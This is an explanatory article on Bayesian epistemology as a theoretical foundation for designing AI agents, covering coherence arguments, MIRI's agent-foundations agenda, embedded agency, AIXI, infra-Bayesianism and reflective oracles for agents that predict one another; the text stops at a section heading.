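# Bayesian Epistemology as a Foundation for Designing AI Agents: Self-Reference and Group Belief

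## What Bayesian epistemology is and why it was proposed for AI design

Bayesian epistemology is a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how a rational agent should hold and revise its degrees of belief. Its core ideas appear in a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes and are now used in statistics, economics and computer science. In the 2010s, some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, adopted the theory as a foundation for designing artificial agents, which are systems that form beliefs about their surroundings and act to achieve a goal. They wanted to know what good reasoning is for such a system before anyone had to trust one. This led them to two problems where the standard theory offers little help: how an agent should reason about its own beliefs and about the agents that will replace it, and how to combine the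 beliefs of a group of agents.

### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow is 80% confident that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms, the first of which concerns credences at a single moment. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, the credences in them must not be negative and must add up to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true. These rules are the axioms of probability, and credences that obey them are called coherent.

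The oldest argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, is that an agent with incoherent credences will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in some claim A and credence 0.30 in its negation, and will pay for a bet up to its credence times the prize. It will then pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if A is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 105 dollars to receive 100 and loses 5 dollars whether or not A is true. (If the two credences had summed to 0.95, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for 95 dollars and collected the 100.) Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how a bookmaker can construct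 one for every violation of the axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the equally important converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose betting prices obey the axioms.

The argument faces some well-known objections. An agent can decline to bet. A generous bookmaker could reverse every bet and give the incoherent agent a certain profit. Someone who hates gambling may be very confident of a claim and still refuse a cheap bet on it. This last objection carries less weight for an artificial agent, because its designer can stipulate that its choices follow from its credences. But the first two stand, so the theorem shows only that an incoherent agent is exposed to a loss, and whether it actually loses depends on which other agents it meets.

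In 1998, James Joyce offered an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting. It scores credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The incoherent pair above, 0.75 and 0.30, scores 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 scores 0.15125 and 1.05125, which is slightly closer to the truth in both cases. On this measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative. The argument relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls purely epistemic utility, with no practical consequences involved. However, the result depends on squaring the distances. If plain distances are added instead, the two pairs tie at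 0.55 if A is true and 1.45 if A is false.

### Learning and choosing

The second norm, conditionalization, is about change. On learning E, and nothing else, an agent's new credence in a hypothesis H should be its old credence in H given E:

$$P_{new}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The last step is Bayes' theorem. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility E excludes, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

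Suppose a warehouse robot has credence 0.1 that its distance sensor is faulty. A faulty sensor returns an absurd reading 80% of the time, and a working sensor does so 5% of the time. When the robot gets an absurd reading, the "faulty" hypothesis has weight 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the "working" hypothesis has weight 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the robot's new credence in a fault is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64. A second absurd reading would raise it to about 0.97, if the readings are independent given the sensor's condition.

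There is also a betting argument for this norm, using bets made at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 in E and 0.5 in S given E, but would move to 0.6 in S on learning E. A bookmaker sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true, and buys from it, for 50 cents, a one-dollar ticket on S that is void if E is false. If E is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If E is true, the agent gains 8 cents on the first ticket and now values a one-dollar ticket on S at 60 cents, so the bookmaker sells it one at that price. The payouts on the two S tickets cancel, but the agent received 50 cents for one and paid 60 for the other, so it again loses 2 cents overall.

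The robot's starting figure of 0.1 is its prior, the credence it holds before the evidence in question. Neither norm determines what the prior should be. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly where the agent has no reason to do otherwise. The dispute matters in practice because an AI's designer has to choose a prior. If the designer mistakenly gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly 0, no evidence can raise it, because conditionalization only rescales credences. Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt to avoid excluding any computable world, and it uses a prior that covers all of them.

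To choose an action, an agent needs credences and also utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it values each outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each possible state of the world, each weighted by the agent's credence in that state. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the standard norm that an agent should pick an action with the greatest expected utility. Suppose the robot loses 20 units if it stops for an inspection, 100 if it carries on with a faulty sensor, and nothing if it carries on with a sound one. When its credence that the sensor is faulty is 0.1, carrying on has an expected utility of −10 and stopping has −20, so it should carry on. After the first absurd reading, that credence is 0.64 and the expected utility of carrying on falls to −64, so the robot should stop.

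### The 2014 agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wanted to develop this kind of theory much further. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described the programme, and a revised version later appeared as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

Soares and Fallenstein began with a distrust of testing. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillator. The resulting circuit used its board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant would not have shown this. Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine more intelligent than its designers to find many more such unexpected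 solutions, with much higher stakes, so they asked for two things beyond good test results: a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why this system should solve it. Work on the statement could begin at once, although the explanation has to wait until the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to argue that certain theoretical insights have to come before practice where mistakes can cost lives, though they conceded that practice often comes first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no chess move does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. The tree is finite, because a rule declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far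 too big for any computer to search. As *unbounded analysis* recounts, Shannon then described weaker methods that look only some way ahead and judge a position by counting pieces. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, never computed the full tree either. But the full search defines what such shortcuts approximate, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be very hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without it.

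Ideal Bayesian inference appears in the agenda as work that has already been done. Because people know what a Bayesian reasoner is, they could ask a highly capable machine to develop better and better approximations of one. If they had asked it to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone had worked out probability theory, nobody could have checked the results. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, added that a designer who knows probability theory can find out what a system cannot learn by looking for the places where its prior is zero.

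The chess comparison makes the programme look a little better than it is, because chess has exact rules, a finite tree and an undisputed definition of winning, and a robot in a warehouse has none of these. When MIRI put Soares's essay up for discussion, a commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that modern machine learning resembles computer graphics, where there is no right answer, only approximations with different trade-offs, and where people judge techniques by experiment. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said that reasoning was a mass of special cases, before Judea Pearl and others related graphical models to Bayesian inference and made a whole class of ad hoc rules obsolete. Cannell answered that those models replaced expert systems in only a few domains, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks replaced the rest. Cannell has been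 right so far about what drove the field. But Cannell also counted Bayesian inference among the foundations of deep learning, which is roughly the modest claim Soares needed, that the ideal is useful to people who never try to run it.

### Three uses for an ideal

Some of this argument arises because people have different uses for the Bayesian ideal in mind. A designer might treat it as something to build, as a standard for judging other systems, or as a prediction of what capable agents will be like. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, take the contrast between building and predicting from the MIRI researcher Abram Demski and state it in terms of logic. They say that building requires a theory that lets you understand at least one advanced system, while predicting requires a theory that covers all advanced systems, including those whose makers do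 not know how they work internally.

The most literal use of a theory of rationality is to build agents from it, and Demski has said he expects people will at some point be able to do this from the ground up. In a similar spirit, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. Both parts would ideally be Bayesian. The system is meant to have no goals of its own, so it would use the theory of belief but leave out the pursuit of utility. Rice and Manheim report two doubts about building agents this way. Rohin Shah thinks theories of rationality will stay too imprecise to support several further layers of engineering. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that even a precise theory might be too demanding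 to apply to any practical system.

Neither doubt does much to weaken the case for using the ideal as a standard. Soares and Fallenstein mostly defended it in that role, arguing that a theory too idealized to implement can still help people design and evaluate heuristics. For example, a tester can ask any system for its credences in A and not-A and check whether they sum to 1, without assuming anything about how the system works internally. The ideal would fail as a standard, however, if the best that a small computer can do turned out to look nothing like a scaled-down version of it.

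Prediction is the most demanding goal for the theory. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued that the theory would achieve it, though John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was openly working toward it. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the underlying physics but lets people predict things they could never calculate from it. The betting theorems are not enough to support such predictions. They show that incoherent agents can be exploited, but concluding that capable agents will be coherent also requires that somebody actually exploits the incoherent ones, hard enough and often enough that they change or disappear.

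MIRI has since left this line of work. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available. This judgement about timing doesn't settle how good the theory is.

### What the ideal leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) represents the standard theory's agent as Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through a screen, acts only through a controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Any agent that people build will be an embedded agent like Emmy, and four of the simplifications that suit Alexei cause problems for her.

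One is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It follows from the axioms because a logical truth holds in every possibility and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1. A coherent agent is therefore certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will land in. Standard probability theory cannot represent that kind of uncertainty. It also cannot account for Einstein becoming more confident in general relativity in 1915, when he worked out that the theory entails the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because he had no new observation to conditionalize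 on. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences not yet proved, are an attempt to model this kind of reasoning.

Many guarantees about Bayesian learning depend on realizability, the assumption that the agent gives positive probability to the true description of the world. But Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone a large set from which to eliminate the false ones.

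The theory also treats the agent as separate from its world. An embedded agent, which is part of its world, may know itself well enough to be certain that it will not take some action. If it uses conditional credence to calculate that action's expected utility, it must divide by the probability of taking the action, which is 0, and the result is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own choices could not compare its options this way.

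Finally, Bayesian epistemology assumes a single agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that people can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, which undermines this assumption. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, it will betray. But the copy runs the same program, so it must make the same move. Even a single agent like Emmy consists of parts that may work against each other.

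### Reflection and groups

Writers in this area use "reflection" for three different problems. The first arises when a system has credences about its own credences, such as a credence in the sentence "my credence in A is above 0.5". Such sentences can refer to themselves, and self-reference has long produced paradoxes in logic.

The second is trust in one's future beliefs. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle says that your credence in A, on the supposition that your future credence in A will be x, should now be x:

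$$P_{now}(A \mid P_{later}(A) = x) = x$$

This seems right if you expect to learn something in between, and wrong if you expect to be drunk.

An agent may also have to reason about its successors, which may be new machines it builds or later versions of itself. Soares and Fallenstein call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the agent could work out everything a successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the agent, so the agent must judge a smarter successor in general terms. It can't justify trusting the successor simply by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons in much the same way. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves its own soundness in this way is inconsistent.

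A designer could hope that results about groups would show that agents must agree, and would supply a rule for combining coherent agents into one coherent agent. By Aumann's theorem, roughly, Bayesian agents who start from a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. A lasting dispute between a person and a machine, or between two copies of a machine, would therefore be a sign that something had gone wrong with one of them. With a rule for combining agents, anything proved about a single agent would carry over to a team, and Emmy's parts could be combined into one coherent agent.

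## Priors over all computable worlds, and agents that must predict one another

No evidence can raise a prior of 0, so the designer of a Bayesian agent has good reason to exclude very few hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every world a computer could simulate, and around 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define a complete agent called AIXI. The strong theorems about AIXI assume that the true world is among its hypotheses, but those hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Since 2015 researchers have found ways for ideal agents of this kind to predict one another, but only with a device that nobody can build.

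### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next. The weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ depends on how short a program can be and still compute it:

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This quantifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and still gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight. The agent predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, written $\xi$, and updates the weights by conditionalization.

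Realizability, which puts the true world $\mu$ among the hypotheses, has a large payoff, and the proof takes one line. A sum of positive terms is at least as big as any one of them, so for any sequence of observations $x$,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x) \;\geq\; w(\mu)\,\mu(x) = 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

A predictor's surprise at $x$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to $x$. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the agent's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew $\mu$ from the start by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. If the true world has a 1,000-bit program, the agent's ignorance adds at most 1,000 bits of surprise, as much as the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Because this limit holds however long the agent lives, its predictions have to become about as good as those of someone who knows the truth.

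The result doesn't require a stable world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* because most guarantees in machine learning assume that the future resembles the past. That assumption fails when the world contains other agents that learn. Solomonoff's agent can treat a learner as another program to identify.

### AIXI

AIXI adds actions. At step $k$ it sends an action $a_k$ to its environment and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final step $m$. Demski and Garrabrant, who treat AIXI as the formal version of their video-game player Alexei, give its rule as

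$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a computer that can run any program, $q$ is a program for the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ with exactly these observations and rewards, so a program that conflicts with the history so far contributes nothing. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima work back from step $m$ to the present, with each sum averaging over what the environment might do and each maximum selecting the best action.

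Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits in which the left lever always gives a reward of 1, and one of 12 bits in which the right lever does. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. With two pulls remaining, the expected total reward is 1.8 if the agent starts with the left lever and 1.2 if it starts with the right, because it will switch levers if the first pull gives nothing. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever. These totals already include the value of what it might learn from the first pull.

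Hutter proved that, in any environment in the class, the reward the agent expects from the policy it follows approaches the reward that policy actually earns. This does not prove that AIXI learns to act well, because the agent may be badly wrong about policies it never tries. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a "dogmatic prior" that gives very high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent with this prior keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from it, and so never learns that departing from it would not have had this result. Solomonoff's prior can be dogmatic in this way, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language this world has one of the shortest programs.

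### When every hypothesis is false

An agent smaller than its world can't count on realizability, and a simple example shows what may go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 2/3 and that it does so with probability 1/3, and starts with credence 0.5 in each. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so after $d$ more heads than tails the odds are $2^d$ to 1. When heads leads by ten, the agent's credence in the first hypothesis is above 0.999, even though that hypothesis is false.

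The agent won't settle on that falsehood either. The lead is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero as long as the tossing continues, so the agent will at some point be nearly certain of the opposite. But these reversals become rare. After 10,000 tosses, one side typically leads by about 80, and the odds are then around $10^{24}$ to 1.

This agent's credences are coherent and it conditionalizes perfectly, so no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against it. But a bookmaker who knows that the coin is fair can do nearly as well. While the agent is convinced of the first hypothesis, it will pay 66 cents for a one-dollar ticket on heads, which is worth 50 cents on average, and it will do so on every toss. Adding "the coin is fair" as a third hypothesis with a prior of only 0.01 would normally cure it within a few hundred tosses. The trouble is that a designer has to have thought of the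 right hypothesis. (Richard Ngo has a more radical complaint, that useful models of the world are rarely simply true or false.)

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is one reply to this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it can describe some features of the world while leaving the rest open. The agent judges an action by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For the coin, a suitable hypothesis would be that the probability of heads on every toss is between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever has happened before. A fair coin satisfies this hypothesis, although the agent never considered a fair coin in particular.

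The agent declines to buy the ticket on heads for 60 cents because, in the worst case, the ticket is worth 33 cents. It also declines to sell at 60 cents, because the worst case for a seller is that the ticket is worth 67 cents. It will buy at 30 cents. The same caution makes it refuse to buy at 40 cents, which is a good bet if the coin is fair.

A small agent can store a hypothesis like this about a very large world because the hypothesis can leave most of that world unspecified. The theory aims to guarantee that if the true world belongs to one of the agent's sets, the agent will in the long run do at least about as well as the worst case in that set allows. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption but still needs some form of it. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, for example, the hypothesis above is false. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds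 the approach more promising than attempts to attach probabilities to the results of computations, but has a reservation about its method of inventing algorithms and proving good things about them. A superintelligent system might have tinkered further than its designers, so the theory would describe only a system that somebody had actually built from it.

### Predicting an equal

With Solomonoff's prior, the designer no longer has to think of the right hypothesis, as long as the world is computable. That condition can fail when the world contains other agents that use the same prior, because their predictions are not computable. For any predictor that runs on an ordinary computer, it is easy to write a program that runs a copy of the predictor, checks whether it considers 0 or 1 more likely to come next, and outputs the other. The predictor is wrong about this program's output every time.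 So no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences, and Solomonoff's predictor, which can, is not computable.

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs. AIXI is not a program, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. As Wyeth puts it, "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it". Adding the agents' own strategies to the hypotheses doesn't help, as Meulemans and colleagues describe for two agents. If agent 2 adds agent 1's strategy to its hypotheses, its predictions change, and so does its best strategy. Agent 1 must then add this new strategy, which changes agent 1's best strategy, and agent 2's hypotheses are out of date again. The agents need a class of strategies that already contains the best responses to every mixture of its members.

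Such classes exist, but for a long time only toy examples were known. Leike and colleagues give one from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player is called defecting. For each number $t$, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, however long that takes, and then defects forever. Whatever credences a player has over these strategies, its best response is also in the class. Once the class includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in it.

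In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that players repeat forever, assuming that each player gives positive probability to how the others actually behave, which they called a grain of truth. They showed that Bayesian players who maximize expected utility will then come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies in which this assumption holds, so that the result applies.

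Matching pennies shows why it is hard for agents to predict one another. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players learn to predict each other and neither randomizes. Each then picks the winning reply to the move it foresees. They can't both win, so at least one of them has failed to predict the other. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player shows heads with probability exactly 1/2. But a Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless its two options are worth exactly the same to it, and even then randomizing is no better than picking either one.

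Dean Foster and Peyton Young turned this into an impossibility theorem in 2001. They shifted the rewards by tiny random amounts, which gives an exact tie between the options probability zero. The players then stop randomizing and never learn to predict each other. John Nachbar had proved in 1997 that a class of strategies can't have four attractive properties at once. One is, roughly, that for every randomizing strategy, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks a move the randomizing strategy might have picked.

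### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around these results in 2015 using reflective oracles. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The usual kind answers questions only about ordinary programs, so predicting a program that consults the oracle takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

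A question to it has three parts, a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ will output 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. In the 2016 definition by Leike and colleagues, the rules are:

- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1 - p$, the oracle answers no.
- In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

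The third rule does most of the work. Consider a program that asks the oracle "Will I output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2?" and then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. Now let the oracle answer yes with probability $r$, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $r$ is below 1/2, then $1 - r$ is above 1/2, and the first rule requires a definite yes, which means $r = 1$. If $r$ is above 1/2, the second rule similarly requires $r = 0$. Only $r = 1/2$ is consistent. In that case the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, neither of the first two rules applies, and the oracle is free to toss a coin. (Sentences about one's own credences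 produce a similar paradox.)

The third rule also covers programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but may give either answer in between. In effect, it can divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in any way. Leike and colleagues proved that nobody could use a reflective oracle to find out whether an arbitrary program will halt, because the randomness in its answers hides too much information.

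An agent with access to this oracle can approximate the probability of any output by repeated halving, asking first about $p = 1/2$, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It can also choose its best action with a single question. Suppose heads is worth 0.7 to the agent and tails 0.5. The agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.7 - 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6$ and asks the oracle whether this probability is more than 1/2. If the answer is yes, it chooses heads. Calculating the two values and comparing them would not always work, because the agent can only approximate them, and no approximation can reveal an exact tie. The oracle still answers when there is a tie, possibly at random, and either answer is then correct.

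When two such agents play a single round of matching pennies, each knowing the other's program, the oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads with probability exactly 1/2. If the second player were more likely to show heads than tails, the first would do better with heads and would show it for certain. The second would then show tails for certain, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a second player who favours tails, and a first player who favours either side. Neither agent has a reason to randomize, and the equilibrium comes from how the oracle breaks ties.

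The 2016 solution uses the class of all environments that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class, and that a program with access to the oracle can compute the best policy for any environment in it. An environment that contains such a Bayesian agent is therefore among the hypotheses the other agents consider, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

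Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply, because this class lacks the property about deterministic strategies that the theorem requires. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the class doesn't allow rewards to shift by arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, add that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value, because it determines how programs that never halt are treated. The mathematics is valid, but the equilibrium depends on an exact tie produced by a device outside the agents.

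### Playing an unknown game

A grain of truth isn't enough for players to learn their best strategies when they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two reflective agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two-thirds of the time, while the second always shows heads and wins one-third. Each has a dogmatic prior under which it would probably never be rewarded again if it left its pattern. Each is therefore maximizing its expected utility, even though either could win every round by changing its strategy.

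Their remedy is Thompson sampling. At intervals, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences and acts optimally for that environment for a while. It therefore tries actions that a strict maximizer would consider too risky. If all the agents do this, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable environment with any number of agents, and none needs to know at the start that the others exist.

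The convergence theorem for the Thompson sampler has a limitation that matters for safety. It compares the reward the agent will get from now on with the most it could get from now on. If an experiment at step 50 permanently destroys the agent's prospects, both figures are zero from then on and the agent counts as optimal. A cautious Bayesian may never learn, but the Thompson sampler may learn by making an irreversible mistake, and the theorem still holds for it.

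The 2024 paper, which shares two of its four authors with the original, also repairs the original's treatment of known games. Leike and colleagues had written that convergence in known repeated games followed directly from Kalai and Lehrer's result, provided that every player knew the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this claim was not proved, prove it, and show that the players do not need to know this about each other.

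Wyeth and colleagues also acknowledge their weakest assumption, that all the players use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and their outputs can differ wherever the rules don't determine them. The paper finds it "hard to see" how to justify a shared oracle in general, but suggests that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It would also suit copies of one AI system, but there is little reason to assume it for two systems from rival companies.

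### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans its future actions but doesn't predict them. Wyeth gives an example, due to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because each time it would plan to go in and behave properly. To learn from its failures, it would need to treat its own behaviour as uncertain.

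Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and a second, $\zeta$, about its own policy. It picks the action with the highest value, assuming it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts, instead of planning far ahead. Their argument that it would come to act like AIXI required its true policy to be among the policies it considers. This is the grain of truth problem again, with the agent itself as the opponent. They gave no class of policies for which this requirement holds, but Wyeth and colleagues showed that it holds for the policies computable with a reflective oracle, so an agent of this kind can have consistent beliefs about its own policy. The assumption of a shared oracle is also much easier to accept here, because only one agent uses it.

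An agent that predicts its own actions can fail in a new way. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to cross to another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5, and drowning is worth 0. If the agent's credence that it would swim after jumping is only 0.4, then jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays put. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and swim, and would carry out the plan. But AIXI also keeps going back into the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks there may be an unavoidable trade-off between these two failures.

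Catt and colleagues had excluded such cases by assuming a technical condition that they expected all reasonable agents to meet. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this condition can fail even with Solomonoff's prior. For any fixed number of steps that an agent looks ahead, there is a computable environment and a programming language for which the agent never learns to act optimally. An agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes avoids the problem. Wyeth instead tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future actions will act almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

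Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, removes this division. Its agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in. The agent's mixture of hypotheses includes universes in which it acts at random, so no action has a probability of exactly 0, and the agent never has to divide by zero when it compares its options. Wyeth notes, however, that nobody has worked out how such an agent behaves when an action's probability is very close to 0.

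A second consequence is that the agent may cooperate with its copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with credence $\alpha$ that the other has the same policy as itself, and $1 - \alpha$ that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Because they run the same program, they always make the same move, and every match is evidence that they share a policy. After a run of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are $\alpha$ to $(1 - \alpha)m$, where $m$ is the share of the prior on policies that would have defected in every round so far. The agents switch to cooperation once these odds pass 1 to 1, since "if I cooperate, so will the other" is then the better guess.

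With $\alpha = 0.2$ this happens when $m$ falls below 0.25. If policies that always defect against a defector make up more than a quarter of the prior, it never happens, and the two agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues call either outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. They argue that a prior based on program length favours a high $\alpha$, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, whatever the programming language.

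Whether cooperation is rational here depends on an old dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes, and a player's move has no effect on what its copy is doing at the same moment. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also counts what its action indicates, and cooperating is evidence that the copy is cooperating too. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation and because it suits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first reason will persuade only people who already think cooperation is the right choice. Experience can't settle the dispute either, because an agent that cooperates never sees what would have happened if it had defected.

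To support agents of this kind, Meulemans and colleagues adapt the reflective oracle and also define the reflective universal inductor, a device that answers questions about one particular mixture over programs that can themselves consult the device. It ignores programs that never finish instead of dividing their probability arbitrarily, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original idea. However, all the agents that use it must have the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so no agent can plan infinitely far ahead.

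### Why nobody can run these agents

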